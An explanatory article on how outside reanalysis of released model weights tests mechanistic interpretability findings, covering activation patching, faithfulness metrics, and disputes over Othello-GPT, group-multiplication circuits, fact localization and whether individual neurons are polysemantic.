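# How reanalysis of released models changes the reliability of interpretability findings

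## What an interpretability finding is and what it takes to check one

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out how a neural network turns its input into its output. A network's behaviour depends on its weights, which are numbers learned in training. A large language model has billions of them. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers design only the training process, not the weights, and that in almost all cases they do not understand the mechanisms it produces.

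An interpretability finding is a claim about how a neural network works internally, for example that a certain part of it does a certain job. Researchers test such claims by experiment, and they have to choose the test inputs, which parts of the network to disturb, and how to measure the effect. They can make mistakes in any of these choices. If the developer has published the network's weights, anyone can download it and test the claim again, with the original code or with better experiments. This makes findings about released models unusually easy to check in principle, but how often people check them, and what happens to the published claims afterwards, are separate questions.

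### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all the language models in this research are transformers. Text enters a transformer as tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model looks up a list of numbers, an embedding, for each one. The lists then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has several attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and a feed-forward block, or MLP, which works on each position separately. Neither overwrites what was there before. Both add their output to a running total, the residual stream, so that for layer *i*

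$$r^{(i)} = r^{(i-1)} + a^{(i)} + m^{(i)}$$

where, in the notation of Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, *a* is the output of the attention heads and *m* that of the feed-forward block. After the last layer the model converts the total into a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the more probable the model makes it as the next token.

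OpenAI released GPT-2 small in 2019, and interpretability researchers have used it heavily ever since. It has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and one feed-forward block, so there are 144 heads and 12 feed-forward blocks in all, few enough to test one by one. Most experiments in the field depend on replacing one component's contribution while the rest of the model runs as usual. This is possible because each component only adds to a shared total.

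### What researchers claim about them

The most modest claim is that a model's activations (the numbers its components output on a given text) contain some piece of information. To support it, a researcher records the activations and trains a probe, a small classifier, to read a property from them. If the probe can tell French text from other text using only the activations in layer 1, those activations carry information about whether the text is French. Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, stress that this is a correlation. The model may never use the information the probe detects.

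Researchers who propose a circuit make the stronger claim that a specific subset of the model's components and connections produces a particular behaviour. One much-studied circuit consists of 26 attention heads that GPT-2 small uses to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". To test such a claim, researchers have to interfere with the components and see whether the behaviour changes, because correlations are not enough to support it.

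Rai and colleagues separate localization, which finds the components behind a behaviour, from interpretation, which explains how those components produce it. Such an explanation describes an algorithm. For example, a model that has read "Mr Dursley was thin and bold. Mr D" continues with "urs", the next piece of the name. In the standard explanation, one attention head marks each token with the token that preceded it, so "urs" is marked as coming after "D". When "D" appears again, a second head finds the position with that mark and raises the logit of "urs". Algorithms can also be quite alien. Sharkey and colleagues cite a small transformer that learned modular addition (addition that wraps round, as on a clock face) using a Fourier transform, which represents numbers as waves. Researchers understood the algorithm only in retrospect.

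Researchers can identify the right components and still be wrong about the algorithm those components implement. In many interpretability disputes, both sides agree on which heads matter but disagree about the algorithm.

### Activation patching, step by step

The standard causal experiment is activation patching, in which a researcher copies a component's output from one run of the model into another. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes it using two prompts that differ in a single fact.

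1. Clean run: give the model "The Eiffel Tower is in", to which the answer is "Paris", and save the activations.
2. Corrupted run: give it "The Colosseum is in", to which the answer is "Rome", and record the logits.
3. Patched run: give it "The Colosseum is in" again, but replace the output of one chosen component with the output saved from the clean run. Everything downstream of that component recomputes.
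4. Repeat the patched run for each component of interest.

The usual measure is the logit difference, LD, here the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, trust it more than the alternatives. A component that raises the logits of all city names equally drops out of the subtraction, which is what one wants. Probabilities are harder to read, because the same increase of 2 in a logit can add 1 percentage point or 40, depending on where the model started. The effect of the patch is then

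$$\text{effect} = \frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

so that 0 means the patch restored nothing and 1 means it restored the clean answer in full. With invented numbers:

| Run | Logit of "Paris" | Logit of "Rome" | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 15 | 11 | 4 |
| Corrupted | 10 | 12 | −2 |
| Patched | 12.5 | 11.5 | 1 |

Patching one component's output alone moved the logit difference from −2 to 1. That is 3 of the 6 points separating the two prompts, so the effect is 0.5.

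Researchers can also patch corrupted activations into a clean run. Restoring a component in a corrupted run tests whether it is sufficient for the behaviour, while corrupting it in a clean run tests whether it is necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of a toy circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron there responds to the two words together. If both words are missing from the corrupted prompt, restoring the head alone does not make the model produce "Prize", because "Peace" is still absent. Corrupting the head in a clean run stops the model from producing "Prize".

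Redundancy causes the opposite error by making a component look less important than it is. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, use an example from the philosophy of causation in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's hits first. Without her throw, Billy's rock would have broken the bottle, so a naive test finds that her throw made no difference. Likewise, language models contain backup heads that become active only when the main ones are disabled. In one experiment that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, the backups compensated for about 70% of the effect of disabling the main component, which would make that component look less than a third as important as it is.

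Patching can detect only components that handle the difference between the two prompts. The Eiffel Tower and Colosseum prompts are both in English and both ask for a location, so a component that recognises English, or questions about location, will score about zero even if the model needs it. A result for one set of prompts does not necessarily hold for others. Zhang and Nanda also found that the set of important-looking components could change with how they corrupted the prompt.

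### Faithfulness

Once a researcher has assembled a candidate circuit, the obvious test is to switch off everything else. Switching a component off, or ablation, means replacing its output with something neutral, often its average over many texts. Faithfulness is how closely the circuit then reproduces the whole model's behaviour. Arora and colleagues define it as

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(\text{circuit}) - m(\text{nothing})}{m(\text{whole model}) - m(\text{nothing})}$$

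where *m* is the average of some measure such as the logit difference, and "nothing" is the model with every component under study ablated. Suppose the whole model scores 4, the fully ablated model 1 and the circuit on its own 3.4. Faithfulness is 2.4 divided by 3, or 0.8.

That looks good, but a second test ablates the circuit and keeps the rest of the model. If the remainder still scores 2.5, half of the behaviour (1.5 out of 3) survives without its supposed mechanism. Arora and colleagues call this second ratio completeness, and a perfect circuit scores 0. In Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, they came close to perfect on both measures with about 200 neurons, for the task of matching a verb to a singular or plural subject. Many circuit papers report faithfulness more prominently. As Vaidyanathan and colleagues note, it shows how much performance a circuit can support, but not how far the intact model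 depends on that circuit. Faithfulness can also make a circuit look better than it is. Some heads push against the right answer, and a researcher who leaves those out may match the full model's score with only half of the components that help.

Neither ratio tests the algorithm. A circuit can score 1 and 0 while the published description of what its heads compute is wrong.

### Reproduction, reanalysis and replication

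Suppose a paper reports a faithfulness of 0.8 for a circuit in GPT-2 small. Researchers who rerun the paper's own analysis on the same weights to check the 0.8 are attempting a reproduction. If they keep the same weights but change the prompts or the ablation method, or ask a question the paper didn't address, they are doing a reanalysis. Looking for the circuit in another model is replication, even if that model is GPT-2 small retrained from scratch with a different seed (the number that fixes the random choices in a training run).

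Other fields make the same distinctions in slightly different words. The Center for Open Science (2026), in *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility*, uses "robustness" to mean that a finding holds up under other reasonable analyses of the same data, and *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2020) uses "robust" in much the same sense. In interpretability, "the data" could mean either the model or the prompts. The model is the object of study, so it seems best to class new prompts on the same weights as reanalysis.

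The University of Stirling, in *Landmark study shows data sharing key to reproducibility*, describes a successful reproduction as a basic accuracy check. It shows that the reported numbers match the analysis, but the theory may still be unsound. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) shows a similar gap in a replication, on open models, of a published claim that a language model plans the last word of a line of verse at the line break before it. The experimenters reproduced the original paper's curve for the effect of intervening at the line break, but their probes did not recover the internal features that were supposed to explain that effect. They also had to guess how strongly to intervene because the original paper did not report it.

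### What each level of release permits

How much of this an outsider can do depends on what the developer and the researchers have made public. Each row of the table adds to the rows above it.

| Public material | What it permits |
|---|---|
| Paper only | Criticising the reasoning; rebuilding the analysis on some other model, with guesses for missing settings |
| Analysis code | Seeing every setting; running the identical procedure on another model |
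| Final weights | Reproducing and reanalysing the finding on the original model |
| Training checkpoints | Finding out when in training a mechanism appears and whether it lasts |
| Training data and training code | Tracing a mechanism to what the model learned from; retraining with another seed or altered data |

Access to a model's final weights matters most. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026), in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, ask which kinds of research each type of model can support. For mechanistic work, they answer "No" for closed models, which outsiders can use only by sending text and reading the reply, and "Sometimes" for models with public weights, because some questions also require the data or the training code.

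Developers often don't release the items in those last rows of the table. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Meta's Llama models come with code for running them but none for training them, which is why experts typically don't call them open source. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) recommends sharing checkpoints, the copies of the weights that developers save during training, so that researchers can study the dynamics of training. A few projects publish everything. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes a Swiss model family whose developers have released final weights, major intermediate checkpoints, training code and all the training datasets.

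### The same specimen, again and again

Released weights allow more than a shared dataset does. An economist who downloads a household survey can run a different regression on it, but cannot go back and ask the same households a new question in the same year. A researcher who downloads GPT-2 small can run new experiments on the same network that the original paper studied, such as giving it a sentence the paper did not test or ablating a head the paper ignored. Sharkey and colleagues remark that this degree of access and control is not possible in biological systems. A neuroscientist, for example, cannot send a colleague an identical copy of a brain to damage and restore at will.

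It is cheap as well. GPT-2 small runs on an ordinary laptop, and Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, observe that interpretability research needs fewer resources than work in other fields. (Experiments on the largest released models are another story.)

Downloaded weights also stay the same, whereas companies revise and retire their closed models. Michaelov and colleagues cite a test of recognising prime numbers that other researchers gave to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Scores for the same model differed by as much as 60% between versions. Both of those GPT-3.5 versions are no longer available, so nobody can repeat the test on them. With downloaded weights, differences in hardware, software or numerical precision can still shift the results a little, and a prudent researcher keeps a copy in case the download disappears.

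Although findings about a released model are easy to check, even a thousand careful experiments on GPT-2 small test only one network from one training run.

### Five outcomes of a check

Take an invented claim, that in some model the fifth head of layer 7 closes open quotation marks. A later study might leave it in any of these states:

- Confirmed: another team patches the head using its own prompts and finds an effect of the same size.
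- Refined: the head does the job, but it depends on a feed-forward block in layer 6 that the first team missed.
- Narrowed: the effect is there in short quotations and vanishes in those longer than 50 words.
- Reinterpreted: the measurements hold up, but the head detects the ends of sentences, which is where the quotations in the test prompts happened to close.
- Overturned: the original code patched the wrong token, and with the bug fixed the effect is gone.

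Every outcome except confirmation is a revision, meaning a documented change to the published claim. The outcomes are not sharply separated. If a claim holds for only a handful of prompts, one reader will call it narrowed and another will call it overturned. The kind of check also limits which outcomes are possible. Failing to find the head's counterpart in a different model cannot overturn a claim about the first model, and can at most narrow a claim extended to language models in general.

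### Four steps to a correction

Four things must happen before a published error stops misleading readers. The material needed to check the finding must be available. Somebody must examine it closely enough to find the error. That person must publish the result, and readers must then change what they believe and build on.

Some invented probabilities show how quickly the losses mount. Say that the material is available for 50% of mistaken findings, that somebody then spots the mistake in 20% of those cases, that half of the people who spot one publish it, and that 40% of published corrections change readers' minds:

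$$0.5 \times 0.2 \times 0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.02$$

Out of 100 errors, outsiders could check 50. They find 10 and publish corrections to 5, and readers absorb 2 of those corrections. If every developer and every author released everything, outsiders could check all 100 errors, and readers would absorb 4 corrections, leaving 96 errors standing. Release would probably achieve more than that in practice, because more people would check findings if checking were easier. If the chance of detection also doubled, readers would absorb 8 corrections. The calculation also understates the value of checking because it counts all errors equally, while people are more likely to check an influential claim than an obscure one.

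The later steps are weak in interpretability for reasons that have little to do with access to model weights. Lan and colleagues describe critiques, reproductions and negative results that sit in forum posts, Discord servers and Twitter threads, where newcomers are unlikely to find them and they can be permanently deleted. Checking someone else's paper takes time and brings little prestige compared with publishing something new. Peer review does not reliably make up for this. Lan and colleagues point to two peer-reviewed papers that gave contradictory explanations of the same mechanism. A third paper was needed to establish that each was partly correct and that differences in method had made them impossible to compare.

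## Four explanations that later teams disputed

Between 2023 and 2026, researchers disputed four well-known accounts of what happens inside neural networks. They mostly accepted the original measurements but disagreed about what those measurements meant. Some needed the original weights, while others could train and study a new network of the same kind.

### The board inside Othello-GPT

In the board game Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board. A move flips every opposing disc caught in a line between the new disc and another of the same colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, only on lists of moves, without the rules or any information about the board. It had eight layers and a vocabulary of 60 tokens, one for each square a player can choose (the four central squares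 start full). After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, against 93.29% for an untrained copy. The model had not just memorised games, since a version trained without any game that opened on the square C5 still erred only 0.02% of the time.

One possible explanation is that the network keeps track of the board. To test this, Li and colleagues trained probes to read each square as black, white or empty from the network's activations. Linear probes, which can only add up activations with fixed weights, got at least 20.4% of squares wrong, not much better than the 26.7% they got wrong on an untrained network. Probes with a hidden layer, which can combine activations in more complicated ways, got the error down to 1.7%. The team concluded that the network represents the board, but not in a linear form.

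They also tested whether the network uses this representation. They adjusted the activations by gradient descent until the non-linear probe decoded a board with one disc changed, then continued the forward pass. The network's predicted moves fitted the altered board.

The team released its code and trained weights, which Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) reused in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*. They labelled each disc by whether it belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), instead of by colour, and trained linear probes to predict these labels. Wattenberg had also co-written the original paper.

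| Probe | Labels | Accuracy at the first layer measured | Accuracy at the best layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Black, white, empty | 62.2% | 75.0% |
| Non-linear | Black, white, empty | 63.4% | 98.7% |
| Linear | Mine, yours, empty | 90.9% | 99.6% |

The choice of labels matters because a disc can switch between "mine" and "yours" without changing color. Suppose Black opens at C5, flipping the white disc on D5, and White replies at E6, flipping the black disc on E5. The disc on D4 stays black throughout, but it is "yours" after Black's move, when it is White's turn, and "mine" after White's reply, when it is Black's turn.

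Suppose the network stores a number *m* for D4 that is +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours". Here *m* goes from −1 to +1 while the disc stays black. To recover the colour, a probe also needs to know whose turn it is. Call that *t*, with +1 for Black and −1 for White. The disc is black exactly when *m* times *t* is 1, and a linear probe cannot multiply. Its score has the form

$$s = am + bt + c$$

and would have to be positive in both of the black cases, where *m* and *t* are equal, and negative in both of the white cases, where they differ. The scores of the two black cases add up to 2*c*, and so do the scores of the two white cases. The same number would have to be positive and negative at once.

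The disappointing accuracy of the linear colour probes also makes sense now. Li and colleagues counted about 53% of squares as empty. A probe that recognises the empty squares and guesses the colour of the other 47% will be right about 76% of the time, which is roughly the linear probes' accuracy.

Nanda and colleagues then repeated the intervention experiment with a much simpler method. To change a disc from "yours" to "mine", they added the "mine" direction to the residual stream at every layer. They compared the network's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board, counting both illegal moves predicted and legal moves missed as errors. Over 1,000 test positions, the network averaged 2.72 errors with no intervention, 0.12 with the original gradient method and 0.10 with simple addition. For removing a disc, the averages were 2.73, 0.11 and 0.02. The original intervention had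 therefore shown that the board representation affects the network's moves, but its success was not evidence that the representation was non-linear.

The linear reading also allowed further analysis, because anything read linearly from the residual stream can be split into contributions from individual components. Nanda and colleagues found attention heads that attend only to one player's moves. They also found that the explanation is limited late in the game, because from about move 30 onwards the network often computed the legal moves correctly at an earlier layer than the full board. It probably uses some shortcut for the endgame. The board representation still affects the output there, since altering it in 1,000 endgame positions changed the predicted moves as expected, with 0.112 errors on average.

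In terms of the five outcomes, the later team confirmed that Othello-GPT represents the board and uses that representation, but reinterpreted its form. They write that their results "do not contradict" the earlier ones, which is a little generous, because the first team called the representation "nonlinear" in their abstract. A retrained copy would probably have given the same answer, but a sceptic could have objected that it had learned a different code from the original. The later team ruled out that objection by working on the original weights.

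In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) tested whether seven language models, including GPT-2, T5, Mistral and Llama 2, learn the Othello board. They reported up to 99% accuracy in recovering the board layout without supervised labels, and found that the models had learned similar board features. This replication on new networks strengthens the claim that sequence models learn the board, but it does not test how the original Othello-GPT encodes it.

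### How networks multiply in a group

In mathematics, a group is a set of reversible operations in which doing one and then another always has the same effect as a single operation in the set. The symmetries of an equilateral triangle form a group of six: doing nothing, two rotations and three flips. Researchers have trained small networks to take two operations from a group and output the combined operation. A popular test case is S5, the group of 120 ways to rearrange five objects, which gives 14,400 possible pairs.

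In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) proposed that such networks work with matrices. Each symmetry of the triangle corresponds to a 2-by-2 matrix that moves the corners the same way, and multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined symmetry. Mathematicians call this correspondence a representation of the group. The proposed algorithm computes operation *a* followed by operation *b* in three steps.

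1. Look up the matrices for *a* and *b*.
2. Multiply them.
3. For each candidate answer *c*, multiply the result by the inverse of *c*'s matrix and add up the diagonal entries (the trace). This is the logit of *c*.

$$\text{logit}(c) = \operatorname{tr}\left(M_b M_a M_c^{-1}\right)$$

In this example, *a* is the flip that swaps corners 2 and 3, and *b* is the rotation that takes corner 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and 3 to 1. Applying *a* and then *b*, corner 1 stays put and then goes to 2, corner 2 goes to 3 and then to 1, and corner 3 goes to 2 and then back to 3, so the combination is the flip that swaps 1 and 2. For that candidate, the matrices cancel to the identity matrix, whose trace gives a score of 2. Doing nothing and the two rotations each score 0, and the other two flips each score −1. The right answer always scores highest because the identity has the largest trace of any matrix in this representation.

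The evidence was that the networks' weights, activations and logits matched the entries and traces of such matrices. Ablations of the matching parts also supported the explanation. In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained their own one-hidden-layer networks on S5 and S6 (the 720 arrangements of six objects) and described a different algorithm.

Their account uses cosets, which are equal-sized batches of operations that share some property. The triangle's six symmetries fall into three batches of two according to where they send corner 3. In the example, *a* sends corner 3 to 2 and *b* sends 2 to 3, so the combined symmetry leaves corner 3 in place. The only two symmetries that do this are doing nothing and swapping corners 1 and 2. The same reasoning for corner 1 shows that the combination sends 1 to 2, which leaves only the swap. A network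 can find the answer by narrowing down batches in this way, without multiplying matrices.

Both teams had carefully studied the same general kind of network, and both had evidence for their explanations. Their evidence overlapped because cosets and matrices are closely related. For example, a weight that depends only on where a symmetry sends corner 3 can also be written in terms of the entries of that symmetry's matrix. A good match with one description therefore does not rule out the other.

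Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying and Verifying Mechanistic Interpretations*, trained networks again and found structure that both teams had missed. Their account centres on a set of vectors that the matrices shuffle among themselves, such as the three corners of the triangle. In a simplified example with invented numbers, corner 1 has the value 3, corner 2 has the value 1 and corner 3 has the value −4. Suppose a candidate answer would send corner 1 to corner 2. The network checks this by comparing the value of the corner to which *a* sends corner 1 with the value of the corner that *b* sends to corner 2. If these are the same corner, *a* followed by *b* takes corner 1 to corner 2, and the difference is zero.

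For the correct answer, the swap of 1 and 2, all three checks give zero:

- 1 to 2: *a* leaves 1 at 1, and *b* reaches 2 from 1, so the difference is 3 − 3.
- 2 to 1: *a* sends 2 to 3, and *b* reaches 1 from 3, so the difference is −4 − (−4).
- 3 to 3: *a* sends 3 to 2, and *b* reaches 3 from 2, so the difference is 1 − 1.

For the candidate "do nothing", the differences have sizes 7, 7 and 0, which total 14. The output layer lowers each candidate's logit in proportion to its total, so the logit for "do nothing" falls by 14 units while the correct answer's logit stays the same.

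This explains what the earlier teams saw. The value that the network computes from *a* is the same for every symmetry that sends a given corner to the same place, which produces the coset pattern. That value is also a projection of the corner's position after *a*'s matrix has moved it, which produces the match with representations. Chughtai and colleagues were right that the network uses representations, but wrong that it multiplies *a*'s matrix by *b*'s. Stander and colleagues described a real pattern, though it doesn't account for the whole computation.

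Wu and colleagues tested their explanation by turning it into a proof, from the weights, that the network reaches at least a certain accuracy over all pairs. Running all 14,400 pairs would also give such a guarantee, without any understanding of the network. A compact proof must use less computation, which it does by relying on the explanation. It must also allow for the largest error that the unexplained part of the weights could cause. Suppose that according to the explanation the correct answer leads its nearest rival by 10 units. If the unexplained part can shift that gap by at most 4, the answer is guaranteed to be right, but if it could shift the gap by 12, the proof can't guarantee that answer.

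For S5, their proofs took about a third of the time of brute force and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks they had trained. They could not get a useful guarantee from the earlier explanations alone. A proof is a more demanding test than a correlation because anything the explanation omits weakens the guarantee. But a failed proof is somewhat hard to interpret. For the other 55% of networks, the explanation might be wrong or incomplete, or it might be right and the worst-case assumptions too pessimistic.

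The result reinterprets both earlier accounts. Nobody needed the original weights, since the networks are small and each team trained its own. But this means the teams were explaining different networks, so their explanations could have differed because the networks did. The 45% figure also shows that a description can fit many training runs on one task without demonstrably fitting all of them.

### Where a model stores a fact

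A language model that completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle" must have that fact somewhere in its weights. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for it in GPT-2 XL, a larger relative of GPT-2 small with 48 layers and 1.5 billion weights. Their method, causal tracing, is activation patching with a corrupted run that keeps the same sentence but adds random noise to the embeddings of the subject, "The Space Needle". The noise lowers the probability of "Seattle". The researchers then restore the clean activations at one position in one layer at a time and measure how much of the probability returns.

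The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points across about a thousand facts. Restoring only the layer 15 activations at the subject's last token recovered 8.7 of those points. Separate experiments on heads and feed-forward blocks suggested that the feed-forward blocks in the middle layers were responsible. The team proposed that these blocks store facts and recall them when the model reaches the end of the subject's name.

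They then built an editing method, ROME, which changes a single weight matrix in one of those feed-forward blocks. After an edit, the model might place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, even in sentences that differed from the one used for the edit. This seemed to be strong evidence that they had found the right location. They released their code and a dataset of facts for testing edits, and the models were already public.

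In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase, Bansal and colleagues worked mainly on GPT-J, a public 28-layer model that Meng and colleagues had also edited. They traced 652 facts that the model reproduced correctly. ROME and a successor method edit GPT-J within layers 4 to 9, but tracing peaked in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20 for many facts. If the peak shows where a fact is stored, edits at layer 6 should work best on facts whose tracing peaks at layer 6.

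Across facts, the correlation between the tracing effect at layer 6 and the success of an edit there was about −0.13, so facts that seemed to be stored in that layer were, if anything, slightly harder to rewrite there. The choice of layer predicted an edit's success far better than tracing did, and adding the tracing result hardly improved the prediction. The team also tried several other kinds of edit, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Tracing helped predict success in only one of them, and only a little. In that task, which closely resembles causal tracing, the edit had to make the model recall the fact despite noise on the subject.

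The residual stream helps explain this result, because each layer adds its output to the stream and an edit can therefore override a fact at many layers, including layers that don't store it. Suppose the feed-forward blocks in layers 5 to 7 together add 3 to the logit of "Seattle", and layer 12 adds nothing. If a researcher edits layer 12 to add 8 to the logit of "Portland" when the subject is the Space Needle, the answer changes, even though layer 12 had no part in recalling the original fact.

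Meng and colleagues had some evidence linking tracing to where edits work best. They applied the edit at various layers and token positions. On average, the edits that carried over best to rephrased sentences without disturbing other subjects were in the middle layers at the last token of the subject, the region that tracing had identified. Hase and colleagues asked whether tracing an individual fact shows where to edit that fact. The average can identify a good region even when the differences between facts are useless for choosing a layer. Hase and colleagues undermined the inference from "restoring this layer brings the fact back" to "this is the layer to edit", and with it the use of successful edits as evidence for where facts are stored. They did not show that tracing is wrong about where information flows during a run. The tracing measurements stand, so this is best classed as a reinterpretation.

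Testing this required GPT-J's original weights, because another training run might store the same fact in different layers. A retrained copy could not have shown whether the tracing peaks in GPT-J predict how well edits to that model work. Many academic groups also could not have afforded to retrain a model of that size.

Later work on neurons, the individual units inside the feed-forward blocks, is consistent with facts being spread out. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, and that these neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. Many researchers had long thought that single neurons were too muddled to interpret this way.

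### Neurons with unrelated meanings

The belief that neurons mix unrelated concepts comes largely from work on InceptionV1, an image-recognition network whose weights are public. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) described a polysemantic neuron in it, meaning one that responds to unrelated things, in this case cat faces and the fronts of cars. The paper also described a circuit in which one neuron detected only cars, but the next layer seemed to spread that car feature across several neurons that mostly detected dogs. The leading explanation was superposition, in which a network with more concepts than neurons stores several unrelated concepts in each neuron. This works as long as those concepts seldom occur together.

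If that is right, reading individual neurons is close to hopeless. Much of the field therefore turned to sparse autoencoders, separate networks trained to rewrite a model's activations as a small number of active features, each ideally with a single meaning.

In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, one of the original authors, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that he and his colleagues had misread their best-known examples. He now works at Goodfire, an interpretability startup, and presents the essay as a working hypothesis. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, he now thinks the neuron for cats and cars detects a V shape common to both. If the car detector were hidden in superposition among dog detectors, later neurons would have to recover the car signal from that combination, and Cammarata reports that none of them does. He adds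 that he never saw another such circuit and knows of no other published example.

He also retrained InceptionV1 with later improvements in architecture, keeping its size and training data the same. He and his colleagues had found almost no interpretable neurons in the original's last layer, but in the improved version he counts 99–100% as easily interpretable. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller ones had coarser concepts instead of mixing unrelated ones, such as one neuron for all cars where a larger network had separate neurons for many kinds of car. This is evidence against the idea that a shortage of neurons forces a network to mix concepts. It is only indirect evidence about the original network, because the improved version has different weights and a different architecture.

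Cammarata also retrained the original architecture. Its deep layers were messy again, so he followed the least legible neurons as they developed. They seemed to expand into neighbouring concepts rather than arbitrary ones, a pattern he calls recursive generalization. In a language model, for example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally the phrase "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron could easily think these meanings were unrelated. Seeing the connection requires copies of the network saved during training.

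For language models, Cammarata gives preliminary figures from Qwen3-32B, a public model from Alibaba. He counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately, as two "poles". Roughly 90% of poles have one main job, another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. Earlier estimates were far lower. A 2023 project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Some of the difference may come from better tools and newer models, and some surely comes from the definition of a job. He says the percentages depend on the threshold for weak activations and on what counts as "one thing". For example, a neuron for the Titanic that also responds weakly to steam engines could be counted as having one job or two.

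A more technical paper followed on 10 November. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer has many small feed-forward blocks (experts) and a router sends each token to a few of them. They reported three main results:

- Switching off the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations on each pass raised the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, by only 2.9%.
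- Most neurons had a single function, or one function that accounted for nearly all of their causal effect.
- Given a short written description of a neuron, a second model could tell with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire in a passage, when the alternative was random text. Replacing the neuron's strong activations with ones simulated from the description undid 73% of the damage done by ablating it, as a share of the most that could be undone.

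These tests are much better than an impression from browsing examples, especially the simulation, which checks whether a description is good enough to stand in for the neuron. The 95% is less impressive because random text is an easy contrast. A neuron for Colorado will seldom fire strongly in a random passage. It would be much harder to tell passages about Colorado in which the neuron fires from similar ones in which it does not. The descriptions also work best for strong activations, and Tigges and colleagues concede that some neurons really are polysemantic.

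The essay drew a lot of attention, and *Media Monitor* relays three replies. Chris Potts of Stanford University called it little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said that people understand under 0.01% of how the best models work, and objected that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who led the Othello reanalysis, found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the big picture. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reported that OpenAI had discussed acquiring Goodfire or partnering with it, and that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

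Other researchers ran experiments. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, asked whether the sparsity result holds beyond one model. Across 23 open models, this study measured how many neurons a model must keep on each token for its loss to rise by no more than 2.9%. The share of neurons fell as models grew, from 37.9% in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 21.5% in the largest. But the number of neurons rose in every family of ordinary models (those without experts):

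| Family | Model sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

Even if each of those neurons has one clear meaning, nobody can read 286,000 of them to understand how a model chose one word. Goodfire's own model is less sparse when the count includes an expert that is always switched on, which the original figure left out. The model then keeps about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule, not 7.8%. inneratom-ai also found that in two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router, which sorts the tokens before the neurons receive them. It is still unknown whether this applies to the model Goodfire tested.

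None of this contradicts the claim that most neurons have one main function, and some independent work is more favorable to it. Earlier in 2026, Arora and colleagues had found that neurons are as sparse a basis for describing a model's computation as the features of sparse autoencoders. Shone and Dunlap, at Anthropic, looked at what neurons add to a model's output as well as at what makes them fire. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Their example is a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that adds "John" when the prompt is about John the Ripper, a program for cracking passwords, and also when it is about who wrote the fourth Gospel. The neuron would seem polysemantic from its inputs alone, but its output is the same both times. This measure is narrow, because it would miss a neuron that contributed one concept in recipes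 and an unrelated one in legal documents but never both at once.

In a companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested neurons as practical tools. Neurons chosen for their meaning generally detected harmful text better than keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. These neurons also steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did, which would be unlikely if their meanings were arbitrary.

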